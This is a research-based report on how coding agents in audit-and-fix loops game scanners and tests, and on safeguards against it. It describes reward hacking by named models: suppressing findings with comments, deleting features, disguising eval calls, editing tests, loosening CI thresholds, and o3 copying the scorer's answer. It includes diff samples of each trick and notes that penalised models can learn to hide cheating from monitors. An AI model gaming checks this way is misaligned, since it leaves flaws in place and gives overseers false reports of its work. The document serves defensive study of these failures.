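The best of ten tools reported 37% of the barriers as errors or warnings. Including prompts for a manual check raised the best result to 41%. All ten tools together found 71% and missed 42 barriers, including links distinguished from other text only by colour. A gate usually runs one tool, so 37% is closer than 71% to what a team could expect.

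One reader of the team's post said that checkers are designed for real sites, so an artificial page would skew the results. Another said the results overstated how well the tools perform because the page had no date pickers, tabs or other complex controls, which cause many serious problems and which tools handle badly.

*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) used real pages instead. Expert audits of 11 scholarly platforms had recorded 78 problems on 24 pages. Each problem was one page failing one success criterion, a testable requirement in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). The rule-based checker axe-core had 90% precision but only 36% recall, so it found about 28 of the 78 problems. Fixing everything it correctly found would leave about 50 problems.

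The experts had used axe to find some of the 78 problems, which makes its recall look better than it would against a fully independent audit. On the other hand, the researchers tested saved copies of the pages, and some problems may have been lost in copying, which would lower axe's measured recall.

Mishra and colleagues also built language-model agents that could operate the pages, with one agent for each criterion. The agents found 67 of the 78 problems, including nine of ten keyboard problems that both axe and a model without interactive tools had missed. An example is a control that a keyboard user can enter but not leave. But the agents' precision was only 56%, so a loop that acted on all their findings would make many more questionable edits. Some of the findings counted as wrong could be real problems that the experts didn't list. The researchers had also refined the agents using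 cases from 19 of the 24 pages, so the recall of 86% may not hold on new sites.

Deque, the company behind axe, reports a higher figure in *Automated testing study identifies 57 percent of digital accessibility issues*, which draws on more than 2,000 audits and nearly 300,000 issues. Yet its *Accessibility Coverage Report* says that automated testing found issues under only 16 of the 50 criteria at the level most organisations aim for. *InterA11y* (2026) cites an even lower estimate, that widely used checkers together covered one-sixth of WCAG's criteria.

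These figures measure different things. Suppose a page has 100 pieces of low-contrast text and one control that traps keyboard users. A checker that catches only contrast errors finds 99% of the issues but covers one of the two criteria. After the agent fixes all 100 contrast errors, a person who relies on the keyboard may still be unable to use the rest of the page.

### Goodhart's law

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives the popular form of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is a common explanation for clean audits of bad software, but it fits some cases better than others.

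*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimizing the proxy. The SecEvalPlus example doesn't meet that definition. The unguided programs without alerts were already as likely to be insecure as the rest, so the loop had no useful relationship to destroy. The example shows a gap in the audit's coverage that would exist even if nobody used the audit as a target.

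Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants, which can occur together.

**Regressional Goodhart** comes from choosing whatever scores best on an imperfect measure. In the simplest model, the measure M equals the true goal G plus random error, so choosing a high M selects for lucky errors as well as a high G. If the goal and the error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a patch that scores 3 points above average is, on average, only 1.5 points above average on the true goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. Lighthouse CI's best-of-three rule is a clear example because it favours lucky runs. A loop that keeps the candidate patch with the fewest alerts, as FDSP did in this study, has the same problem, since some candidates have few alerts only because the scanner misses their flaws. Choosing by the measure can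 still beat choosing at random, as long as the team discounts the winning score.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails at the extremes. Among ordinary websites, a higher Lighthouse score may well go with fewer barriers. Matuzović's page had the highest possible score, but he built it to be unlike ordinary websites. This variant is harder to correct for than regressional Goodhart because data from ordinary pages don't show where the relationship fails.

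The RiskyPy results fit **causal Goodhart**, in which someone changes the measure without producing the matching change in the goal. A careful programmer might write code with both fewer alerts and fewer flaws, but guidance from a scanner acts directly on the flagged lines. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and FDSP, the number of working programs without alerts rose by 21, while the number of working, secure programs fell by three. Removing the network setting is another example, since the edit cleared the alert and made some attacks fail without making the application any safer to use.

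**Adversarial Goodhart** involves another party whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. It includes the cobra effect, named after a story from colonial India in which people supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. A coding agent that deliberately gamed an audit would fit this variant, but these cases can be explained without that motive. A model that removes a required setting because a scanner objected to it may be relying too much on the scanner.

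El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish two forms of the law, which matters for deciding when to stop. Under the weak form, pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and under the strong form it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gaps between the measure and the goal are distributed. Occasional very large gaps make harm more likely. The weak form reasonably describes most of the Qwen results on RiskyPy, where alerts fell sharply but security barely changed. DeepSeek's BaxBench results look more like the strong form, because clearing a single alert could make an entire application unreachable.

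### When an incomplete audit still helps

An audit-and-fix loop can be worth running even if it doesn't find every defect. The UK government team compared accessibility checkers to a spellchecker, and still recommended them after its test because they are quick and cheap. If axe correctly identifies 28 of 78 problems and an agent fixes them, users face 28 fewer problems.

That reply holds when most of the findings are real and the agent can fix them without breaking something else. The best security example in Lunghi and colleagues' study is a rule that tells developers to replace Python's standard XML parser with a safer one. The two parsers are similar enough that the change is usually local. Out of 99 cases, DeepSeek solved 30 and broke two programs. Qwen2.5-72B solved nine and broke six, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved none and broke two. So the same rule can be worth automating with one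 model and not with another. The rule against listening on 0.0.0.0 was never worth applying in BaxBench, because every task required that setting.

Rejecting edits that make the audit result worse also helps. In *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues (2026) asked small models to improve the styling of websites without checking each edit. A person scored the sites on 18 criteria and found that 24 of 100 trials improved the site and 20 made it worse. They then built a loop that accepts a change only if the number of violations falls. In a test, the loop rejected all 126 harmful edits.

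That acceptance rule prevents an overall increase in the violations it counts, but it can't protect anything else. When Huang's team checked repairs by hand, they found contrast repairs that had removed violations but changed the colours that showed whether a menu item was selected. An acceptance rule based on the same checker could have accepted them. The loop from Wanscher and colleagues also detected all 57 violations in its own benchmark, but the researchers had planted them. The result shows that the checks work on the problems they were built for, but it doesn't measure their recall on an ordinary website.

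Finally, the reply holds only if people keep looking for the problems the audit misses. Even an audit with low recall can improve the software if the loop takes over routine repairs and reviewers spend the time they save on keyboard tests or access permissions. But if a team treats zero findings as permission to skip that work, the remaining flaws may last longer than they would have without the loop. Lunghi and colleagues point to a related danger, which is that an edit can clear an alert without fixing the vulnerability, removing the one signal that might have led somebody to look at that code.

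## How do agents satisfy a check without fixing the problem?

An agent games a check when it passes the check without fixing the problem. If the check is also a reward in training or the score on a task, researchers call this reward hacking. The agent can do this by changing the finding, the code, the tests or the gate. All four can produce the same clean result, but they look different in a diff, which compares the old and new files line by line and marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign.

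### What the agent changes

The smallest edit hides the finding. In the username lookup, one comment makes Semgrep ignore the line:

```diff
-cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % username)
+cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % username)  # nosemgrep
```

When an agent suppresses a finding with a comment, the program is as vulnerable as before, and the diff shows the same statement with the comment added. If the agent can instead mark the finding as a false positive on the scanner's website, there is no diff to review.

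An agent can also change the code without repairing it, most simply by deleting the feature:

```diff
 def find_user(username):
-    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '%s'" % username)
-    return cursor.fetchone()
+    return None
```

The injection is gone, but so is the lookup. The sign in the diff is a block of removed lines with little or nothing in their place. Alternatively, the agent can keep the dangerous behaviour and rewrite it so that the rule no longer matches. A rule that searches for calls to Python's `eval` could miss this version:

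```diff
-return eval(data)
+run = getattr(builtins, "ev" + "al")
+return run(data)
```

Here a reviewer would see code that is harder to read than the original and still doesn't check the data.

A test that looks up a known user would catch the deleted lookup, unless the agent edits the test as well:

```diff
 def test_find_user():
-    assert find_user("alice") is not None
+    assert find_user("alice") is None
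```

An agent can make a failing test pass by changing the expected result to match the broken code. It can also remove the assertion (the line that compares the actual result with the expected one) or mark the test as skipped. Or it can leave the test file alone and hard-code the answer in the program, for instance by returning a made-up record whenever the name is "alice". A value from the tests that appears in the program itself is a sign of hard-coding.

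Finally, the agent can loosen the gate. If it lowers `minScore` from 0.9 to 0.7 in the Lighthouse CI settings, a page that scores 73 out of 100 passes. Switching off a rule or excluding a folder from the scan also loosens the gate. The change may be a single line, which is easy to overlook in a large pull request.

### Repairs that removed the feature

Repair tools produced patches like these long before language models wrote code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes an early case in which GenProg, a genetic repair tool, had to sort a list. The check tested only whether the output was in order, so GenProg returned an empty list.

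*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined a study that credited GenProg with repairing 55 of 105 defects. For 37 of the 55, no patch produced the right output even on the tests that had guided the repair. Some of the acceptance scripts had checked only that the program ended with an exit code of zero. The other 18 defects had 110 patches that did produce the right output on those tests, but 104 of these amounted to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or leaving a function early. Only two of the 105 defects received a correct patch. Some patches from GenProg and two similar tools also introduced new security flaws, including buffer overflows.

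Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for three, compared with GenProg's two. Deletion is therefore sometimes the right repair, but GenProg's more elaborate search did no better on these defects. When the researchers repeated the runs that had produced wrong patches, using stronger tests, GenProg found no patches. In two early GenProg papers, nine of the 11 defects had received wrong patches, and the other two were in demonstration programs of fewer than 30 lines.

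*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, published the same year by Smith, Barr and colleagues, measured overfitting, which occurs when a patch passes the tests that guided it but fails other tests of the same program. They used faulty student-written versions of six small programs from an introductory course. One set of tests guided the repair and a separate set judged it. The median GenProg patch passed all of the guiding tests but only 75% of the separate ones. For programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were as likely to break something as to fix something.

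The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse. The students never saw the tests, only how many they had passed. Overfitting therefore doesn't require a language model, access to the tests or any intention to cheat.

Current agents also delete features. For *Fixed or Deleted?*, Laura Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests, each adding a small feature to an open-source project. Most of the defects broke a project rule, such as a ban on console output in certain files. Three Claude models worked on every pull request five times in each of three setups. In the first, the agent had to review the change and fix any problems without help. In the second, it received findings from a commercial checker. The third added a warning whenever the agent removed a file from the new feature.

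| Model | Features removed in 125 runs, no findings | With findings | With findings and deletion warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Without findings, the defect was gone in 80% of Fable's runs, but the model had repaired it and kept the feature in only 45%. A team that counted only remaining defects would have reported 80%.

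The 44 deletions are not good evidence of gaming, because the agent had no check to satisfy in those runs. The runs where the agent was given findings are closer to an audit-and-fix loop. In those, the agent knew where the violation was and what the repair should achieve, yet all three models still removed some features. The agents couldn't compile the code or run tests, either of which might have discouraged some deletions. Wynter's company sells the checker, so an independent replication would be useful.

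### Tests that an honest solution can't pass

It is hard to tell from a patch whether an agent meant to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that an agent can pass only by violating the written specification. It starts from 103 hard programming-contest problems in LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which are based on real issues in open-source projects. A language model altered the tests for these tasks so that they contradict the specification.

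Each task has two versions. In the first, one expected answer is wrong. For example, a function has to count the numbers in a range that meet certain conditions, and the altered test passes only if it returns 3, though the right count is 2. The second version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it, so the program would have to return two different answers for the same input to pass both. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that the known correct patch or an empty patch could pass.

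The instructions told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. The models could submit up to ten times and received feedback about failed tests. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the contradictory version, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. The models cheated much less on the contest problems, and GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one wrong answer.

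Zhong and colleagues sorted the passing attempts at the contradictory SWE-bench tasks into four methods:

- editing the tests
- changing how the program compares values, so that a comparison always succeeds
- keeping a hidden record, such as the number of calls so far, and giving a different answer each time
- recognising the test's input and returning the answer it expects

The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passing attempts. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. In one case, a test required an error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in a new kind of object that counts as equal to any string, so both comparisons succeeded. GPT-5 did not break the ban on changing tests, so a reviewer who looked only at the test files would find nothing wrong.

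These rates come from tests of 2025 models on tasks they could not pass honestly. Most ordinary tasks have an honest solution, so the rates there should be lower.

### Gaming when an honest solution exists

Most of the problems in the *EvilGenie* benchmark can be solved. Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, with the visible tests and the script that runs them in the same folder as the solution. They held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten. A person reviewed any run flagged by the held-out tests, a check for edited test files or a language-model judge.

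Nine of the problems were ambiguous, because their tests either accepted only one of several valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. The table converts the paper's percentages for three commercial agents into numbers of problems:

| Agent | Hard-coded answers or edited tests, 145 clear problems | Incomplete shortcuts, 145 clear problems | Hard-coded answers, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|
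| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0 | 2 |

An incomplete shortcut solves only part of the problem, for instance by computing correct answers for small inputs but always returning 0 for large ones. Gabor and colleagues count these shortcuts separately because the agent may have been making its best effort. Including them raises Claude Code's rate on clear problems from 2% to 23%.

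Longer tasks give agents more to exploit. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that an early version of o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies at least 30% of runs, and it occurred in every run of one task. In one example, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the scoring software's memory for the answer the scorer had already calculated, and disabled a step the scorer needed for accurate timing. METR's two detection methods each missed cases the other found, so the true rates may be higher.

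Gabor and colleagues report that METR later found gaming in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%) on the same two sets of tasks. This rate combines HCAST and RE-Bench, so it isn't directly comparable with either rate for o3.

Two benchmarks reduce the need to judge what an agent intended. *SpecBench* (2026) gives agents long system-building tasks and measures how much better they do on visible tests than on held-out ones. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) places a task's solution and hidden tests in a folder that the agent can reach and records whether the agent opens them. Every case it records is a real access, but it can't detect other ways of cheating, so its rates are lower bounds on how often agents cheat.

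### Hidden findings and edited settings

Most of these measurements concern tests. Direct evidence on the two other routes, suppressing real findings and loosening gates, is thin.

The closest figure for suppression is the 19 real warnings that CodeCureAgent misclassified as false. But Joos and colleagues had told the agent to suppress false warnings, so these look like errors of judgement. They don't show how often an agent would add a suppression nobody had asked for.

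Some tools would make such suppressions hard to count. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) examines ai-deep-sast, a Cisco program that runs Semgrep and reports the results. The line `return eval(data)` produces a finding. Adding `# nosemgrep` to the end of the line removes the finding, and the reports don't mention or count the suppression. A team comparing reports from before and after the agent's change would see one fewer finding, as if the agent had fixed the code.

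In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb (2026) counted edits to CI settings in AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests. Of 33,580 pull requests, 2,383 (7%) changed a CI file. Ghaleb did not separate changes that loosened a gate from changes that tightened one, and the count also includes edits that only added a new automated step. Builds succeeded about equally often with and without CI edits (75.6% and 74.9%), which Ghaleb takes as a sign of reliability. But an agent can also make a failing build succeed by removing the failing step, so the success rate doesn't show whether agents fixed problems or loosened gates. The count also covers only YAML files, so it would miss a lowered threshold in a JSON file like the one in the Lighthouse CI example.

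The evidence on edited tests in real projects is somewhat better, and it doesn't suggest that agents are unusually quick to delete them. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that pull requests with agent involvement add tests more often, and modify or delete existing ones less often, than pull requests without it. Because this comparison covers all kinds of work, it could hide a different pattern in the smaller number of cases where an agent is stuck on a failing test.

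New tests can satisfy a coverage gate such as SonarQube's even when they are weak, because the gate doesn't check whether they verify the code's results. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) analysed 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained weak assertions or no explicit ones. Some of these changes may be harmless tidying, and a test without an assertion can still catch a crash, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents game checks.

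### Why agents game checks

Training is the most likely underlying cause. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the behaviour in the rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward comes from tests, honest and gamed passes earn the same reward. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task pass 5% of the time and gamed attempts pass 90% of the time. If the model games one attempt in 20, then 4.5% of all attempts are gamed passes and 4.75% are honest ones. Nearly half of the rewarded attempts are therefore gamed, even though the model rarely games the tests.

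METR similarly attributes gaming in its evaluations to a habit from training on comparable tasks, because models receive no reward for their scores in the evaluations. METR infers this from behaviour and did not observe the training. Countdown-Code, a study that *SpecBench* cites, provides some experimental support. When 1% of the examples in an early stage of training contained cheating, severe reward hacking followed in the later stage that rewarded passing answers.

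Impossible or contradictory demands make gaming more likely. In *EvilGenie*, Codex hard-coded answers to four of nine ambiguous problems but only one of 145 clear ones. An audit-and-fix loop can create such demands by accident. If the gate allows no findings and the scanner raises a false positive, no repair is needed, but the agent still has to make the finding disappear. It can pass the gate by suppressing the finding or rewriting harmless code, but not by reporting that it can't finish.

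In *ImpossibleBench*, models cheated more often on altered versions of easy SWE-bench tasks than of hard ones, so difficulty alone doesn't explain gaming. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need to understand the code before it can find a way around the tests.

Averaged over the models in that study, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on the contradictory versions from 33% to 38%. Audit-and-fix loops rely on this kind of retry, so a higher attempt limit may produce more gamed repairs as well as more real ones.

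Access to the scoring code may matter too. METR suggests that o3 gamed RE-Bench so often partly because it could read the whole scoring function, which made a workaround easier to find and perhaps drew attention to the idea. In August 2026, METR reported that OpenAI agents that had attacked another company's systems during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

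### What instructions, an exit and training achieved

Instructions can greatly reduce cheating, but the effect depends on the wording and the model. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the contest problems with contradictory tests. All four banned changes to the tests. The loosest also told the model to pass every test, while the strictest told it to stop if a test was flawed, explain why, and not tailor the code to the test. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from more than 85% to 33%. Switching from a loose prompt to the strict one had much less effect on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 55% to 50%.

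METR had less success with instructions on a single RE-Bench task. It told o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, and ran it 20 times with each instruction. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to game the task in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when METR told it that the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences.

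One possible reason for the difference is that the strict *ImpossibleBench* prompt gave the model an alternative to cheating, while METR's instructions only prohibited it. The studies used different tasks, so this comparison can't confirm that explanation, but a further experiment by Zhong and colleagues supports it. They told the models to submit the phrase `flag_for_human_intervention` if the task contained an error, which ended the run at once. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. Performance on the unaltered tasks dropped slightly, presumably because models sometimes stopped on tasks they could have finished. In an audit-and-fix loop, the "could not fix" exit gives the agent the same option, provided that the agent knows about it and the gate doesn't treat it as a pass.

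The effect of changes in training is harder to measure, because outsiders can only compare finished models. According to Gabor and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes results on coding tasks that invite reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the held-out tests in 5% of cases and triggered an automatic detector in 14%, while both figures were 1% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic hasn't released the tasks or shown how accurate the detector is. *EvilGenie* gives some independent support, since it recorded no reward hacking by Sonnet 4.5 and a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models. It found no clear trend across all developers, in a set that included models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Gabor and colleagues also warn that newer models may instead be gaming tasks harder than those in the benchmark.

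Developers could train a model against gaming by penalising every case that a monitor detects. METR warns that this may teach the model to hide its gaming, and cites work by OpenAI in which models trained not to exploit a task sometimes switched to cheating that was harder for the monitor to detect. Monitors already miss many cases. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of the cases in contest problems but only 42% to 65% in the larger SWE-bench projects. If a penalty relied on these monitors, 35% to 58% of the SWE-bench cases would still receive the full reward. METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring code and then fixing them, so that the cheating fails even when a monitor misses it.

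### Gaming, honest error and legitimate suppression

A patch that passes the visible tests but fails a held-out test may be an honest mistake, so reviewers need to read it to find out why it failed. Across the three commercial agents in *EvilGenie*, 14 submissions fit this pattern. Seven were reward hacking, three were incomplete shortcuts, and four were honest attempts. Of the honest attempts, three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. Held-out tests also missed three of Claude Code's shortcuts, which passed every test.

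The patch itself often shows whether an agent was evading a check or made an honest mistake. A branch that recognises one particular test input, or an object that compares equal to every string, has no use outside the tests, whereas an honest mistake usually applies the same flawed logic to all inputs. The overcompliance that Lunghi and colleagues found was an honest error, since the models that removed the required network setting were following the scanner's warning, not evading it. When Wynter asked agents to review five changes that contained no defect, agents without findings usually edited the code anyway, even though there was no failing check to evade.

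The agent's record of its work can show what it knew. After o3 had produced the plan to copy the scorer's answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its actions matched what the user wanted. Those answers may reflect a real misunderstanding, but they don't prove one, because an agent can also give a plausible reason for a bad edit. In one *ImpossibleBench* task, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop Django, a web framework, from using outdated setting names. A flawed test expected the outdated name to take priority, and the model wrote code that gave it priority, citing "backward compatibility". The monitor accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misread the task.

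Editing or deleting a test isn't always gaming. Gabor and colleagues say that correcting a test so that it accepts every valid answer could be desirable. *ImpossibleBench* counts any such correction as cheating because the instructions forbade it. In several *EvilGenie* runs, Gemini deleted the test script after its correct solution had passed, apparently because it had learned to clean up its temporary files. A reviewer can tell these cases apart by running the original tests on the final code. If the code passes, it didn't need the edit to pass, but if it fails, the reviewer has to compare the original test with the specification.

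Suppression needs a different kind of evidence, because the code doesn't change and the tests pass either way. When CodeCureAgent classes a warning as false, it passes its explanation on to the part of the agent that makes the edit. Joos and colleagues told the agent to prefer a comment on the flagged line to a broader setting that could cover a whole class and hide warnings about code that doesn't exist yet. Even that line comment, `//NOSONAR`, silences every warning on its line. Semgrep allows a narrower version that names the rule:

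```python
# role can only be one of the three fixed values in ROLES, checked on line 8
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE role = '%s'" % role)  # nosemgrep: sql-injection
```

Here `sql-injection` stands for the rule's full name. A reviewer can check line 8 to see whether the program rejects every other value. The suppression is legitimate if it does; otherwise the suppressed line is still open to attack, whether the agent misread the code or made up the reason.

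## Which safeguards keep the gate meaningful?

A pass is good evidence only if the agent couldn't change the gate and the gate tests more than the agent was trying to satisfy. Software teams developed most of the controls below for human contributors, and the companies that recommend them for coding agents publish little evidence of how well they work.

### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

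An agent that can edit the tests, the rules, the threshold or the CI workflow can pass the gate by changing it. A team can require a named person's approval for those files. On GitHub, this starts with a file called `CODEOWNERS`, which assigns files to people or teams:

```
/lighthouserc.json    @example-org/gate-owners
/.semgrepignore       @example-org/gate-owners
/.github/             @example-org/gate-owners
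/tests/               @example-org/test-owners
/tests/agent/
```

The `.github` folder holds the CI workflows and, in this project, the `CODEOWNERS` file itself. GitHub's *About code owners* recommends giving that file an owner too. GitHub reads the file from the branch the pull request will merge into, so an agent can't escape review by deleting an owner in its own pull request. The last line names no owner for the folder where the agent adds new tests, so any reviewer with write access can approve them, while edits to existing tests still go to their owners.

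The list alone only requests reviews. To make them compulsory, the team has to protect the main branch and turn on required reviews from code owners. GitHub's *About protected branches* and the guide to code owners describe several details that can undo the protection:

- The last matching line takes precedence, so a general line such as `* @example-org/developers` at the bottom would hand every file to the developers.
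- GitHub skips a line with a syntax error, and assigns no owner if the named team doesn't exist or lacks write access.
- One owner's approval is enough, even if the line names several.
- Administrators are exempt from the branch rules by default.
- A required check counts as passed if its status is "skipped" or "neutral".
- Anyone with write access can set the status of a check, unless the team specifies which app must report it. Otherwise, an agent with a general write token could mark its own audit as passed.

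CI may also run the altered gate before the owner approves the change. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the ordinary `pull_request` event uses the workflow file from the pull request's merge commit, which combines the proposed code with the main branch. The settings file normally comes from the same commit. If the agent lowers `minScore` from 0.9 to 0.7, CI applies 0.7 and reports a pass.

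With the `pull_request_target` event, GitHub takes the workflow from the default branch instead, but also gives the job access to the project's secrets. If the gate builds or tests the proposed code, malicious code in the pull request could steal those secrets. GitHub plans to block this event by default from 2 December 2026 in public repositories that have no policy of their own.

A required workflow is safer. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes how an organisation can choose a workflow from a separate repository and require it to pass on every pull request. GitHub ignores any filters that would limit the workflow to certain files or folders. The workflow still has to fetch the threshold from the main branch:

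```yaml
- uses: actions/checkout@v6       # the proposed code
- run: npm ci && npm run build
- uses: actions/checkout@v6       # settings from the main branch
  with: { ref: main, path: trusted }
- run: lhci autorun --config=trusted/lighthouserc.json
```

The settings arrive after the build because the build runs the agent's code, which could otherwise overwrite them. Running the audit on a separate machine would be even safer.

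Some teams can also block edits outright. GitHub's *About rulesets* describes rules that reject any push changing listed files or folders in a private or internal repository. Administrators can exempt the gate's owners, so the owners can still change the files but the agent can't.

These controls slow down some good changes. CodeCureAgent's line-ending repair, for example, needed a matching edit to a test, which would have had to wait for an owner's approval. GitHub's documentation gives no figures on how many bad changes the settings stop. In ImpossibleBench, protected tests would have blocked the test edits that the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder usually relied on, but they wouldn't have stopped GPT-5 from creating an object that counts as equal to any string.

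### Counting suppressions

Suppression comments appear in ordinary source files, so a list of protected files doesn't cover them. A ban on new suppressions would be simple but too strict, since most of the warnings that CodeCureAgent called false really were false. A team can instead keep a register of exceptions in a file that the gate's owners have to approve:

```yaml
- rule: sql-injection
  file: app/roles.py
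  reason: role can only be one of the three values checked on line 8
  approved_by: mkhan
  expires: 2027-06-30
```

CI then blocks any pull request that adds a suppression without an entry. A text search for suppression comments would miss a folder the agent excluded in the settings, or a finding it dismissed on the scanner's website. A more reliable check scans the code with and without suppressions, compares the results, and adds the dismissals from the scanner's records.

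Somebody has to review the suppression again when it expires, because a later change could remove the check on line 8 without touching the suppressed line. An expired entry should alert its owner or fail a nightly job. If it blocked every pull request, it would hold up unrelated work, and developers would be tempted to renew entries without reading them.

The register also helps the team report its results accurately. Suppose a loop starts with 100 findings and the next scan reports 30:

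| What happened to the finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Verified fix | 45 |
| Suppressed in the code | 12 |
| Reclassified as a false positive | 9 |
| No longer scanned | 4 |
| Still open | 30 |

A chart of open findings would show a 70% drop, although the loop produced only 45 verified fixes. Marcelo Oliveira of GitHub recommended this kind of separation to Help Net Security, but did not say how many alerts GitHub's customers suppress or reclassify.

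### Checks the agent hasn't seen

Extra checks can catch a patch that satisfies the original audit but is still wrong. But if CI sends every failure back to the agent, the extra check becomes another target, so its results should go to a person instead.

The simplest such check is a set of held-out tests, which the team stores outside the agent's workspace and runs once the agent finishes. In the 2015 study by Smith and colleagues, separate tests exposed overfitting that the guiding tests had missed. The students overfitted even though they learned only how many tests they had passed, so even a pass-or-fail answer after each attempt may reveal too much. The team has to write and maintain tests that it can't use to guide the agent, and a public project needs a private place for them. Once a failure reveals what a test checks, the team should move that test to the visible set and write a new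 held-out test. Held-out tests can also miss shortcuts, as they did with Claude Code in EvilGenie.

A second analyser can find flaws that the first has no rule for if its own rules are different. Lunghi and colleagues note that Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the most common patterns in their benchmarks, including `eval` and XML parsing. When Bandit's alerts guided Qwen2.5-72B on RiskyPy, the share of programs with a Bandit alert and the share with a Semgrep alert both fell from 74.9% to 8.2%, though Semgrep had played no part in the guidance. But the share of programs that worked and were secure dropped from 34.7% to 30.6%. A team that used Semgrep as its independent check would have confirmed a security gain that the benchmark's own judge didn't find.

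Agreement between tools is stronger evidence when they work differently, as Semgrep and CodeQL do. GitHub's *Autofix for code scanning* gives rerunning CodeQL on a CodeQL alert as an example of how its agent validates a fix, but that only repeats the original check. In the UK government's accessibility test, ten checkers together found nearly twice as many barriers as the best single tool. Each added tool brings false positives, though, so a team may want to block changes only for findings that are absent from the main branch.

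*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Google's security consultancy Mandiant, recommends keeping the script that first proved the flaw and rerunning it on the patched code to test whether the attack still works. The script should also run on the old version in the same environment, because if the attack fails there too, its failure on the patched version doesn't show that the flaw is fixed. The attack could also fail because the patch broke the program, so the test needs to confirm that legitimate requests still succeed.

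Replay works best when the outcome is unmistakable, such as a crash in a C++ program. Czarniak warns that flaws in access permissions or business rules are harder to test. An attack on such a flaw may fail only because the agent built it badly, or the agent may crash an unrelated process and report a success. Even a convincing replay covers just one input, and all 145 wrong patches that Team Atlanta identified had passed a replay. Replay also requires an isolated environment, and it needs a time limit because an agent that keeps rewriting a failed exploit can use up its budget on a single finding.

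Mutation testing checks the tests. A tool plants a small fault in the program and runs the tests to see whether any of them fails. Take a function that decides who may read a record, with one test:

```python
def can_view(user, record):
    return user.is_admin or record.owner == user.name

def test_owner_can_view():
    assert can_view(alice, alices_record)
```

The test runs the function's only line of logic, so coverage is 100%. The tool then replaces that line with `return True`, which lets every user view every record. The test still passes because nothing checks that the function turns other users away. If a developer adds `assert not can_view(bob, alices_record)`, the tests fail when the tool makes the same replacement.

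Mutation testing exposes weak tests that a coverage gate would accept, but it is slow. Running a three-minute test suite against 20 planted faults takes an hour of computing time, unless the tool runs only the relevant tests. Some planted faults also have no effect. For example, changing `count > 0` to `count >= 1` makes no difference if the count is a whole number. No test can catch such a fault, so a gate that required the tests to catch every one would be impossible to pass. Tests that thoroughly check for the wrong behaviour can also score well. Neither CodeCureAgent nor Team Atlanta used mutation testing to accept patches, so their results don't show how many wrong patches it would have stopped.

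### Letting the agent contest a finding

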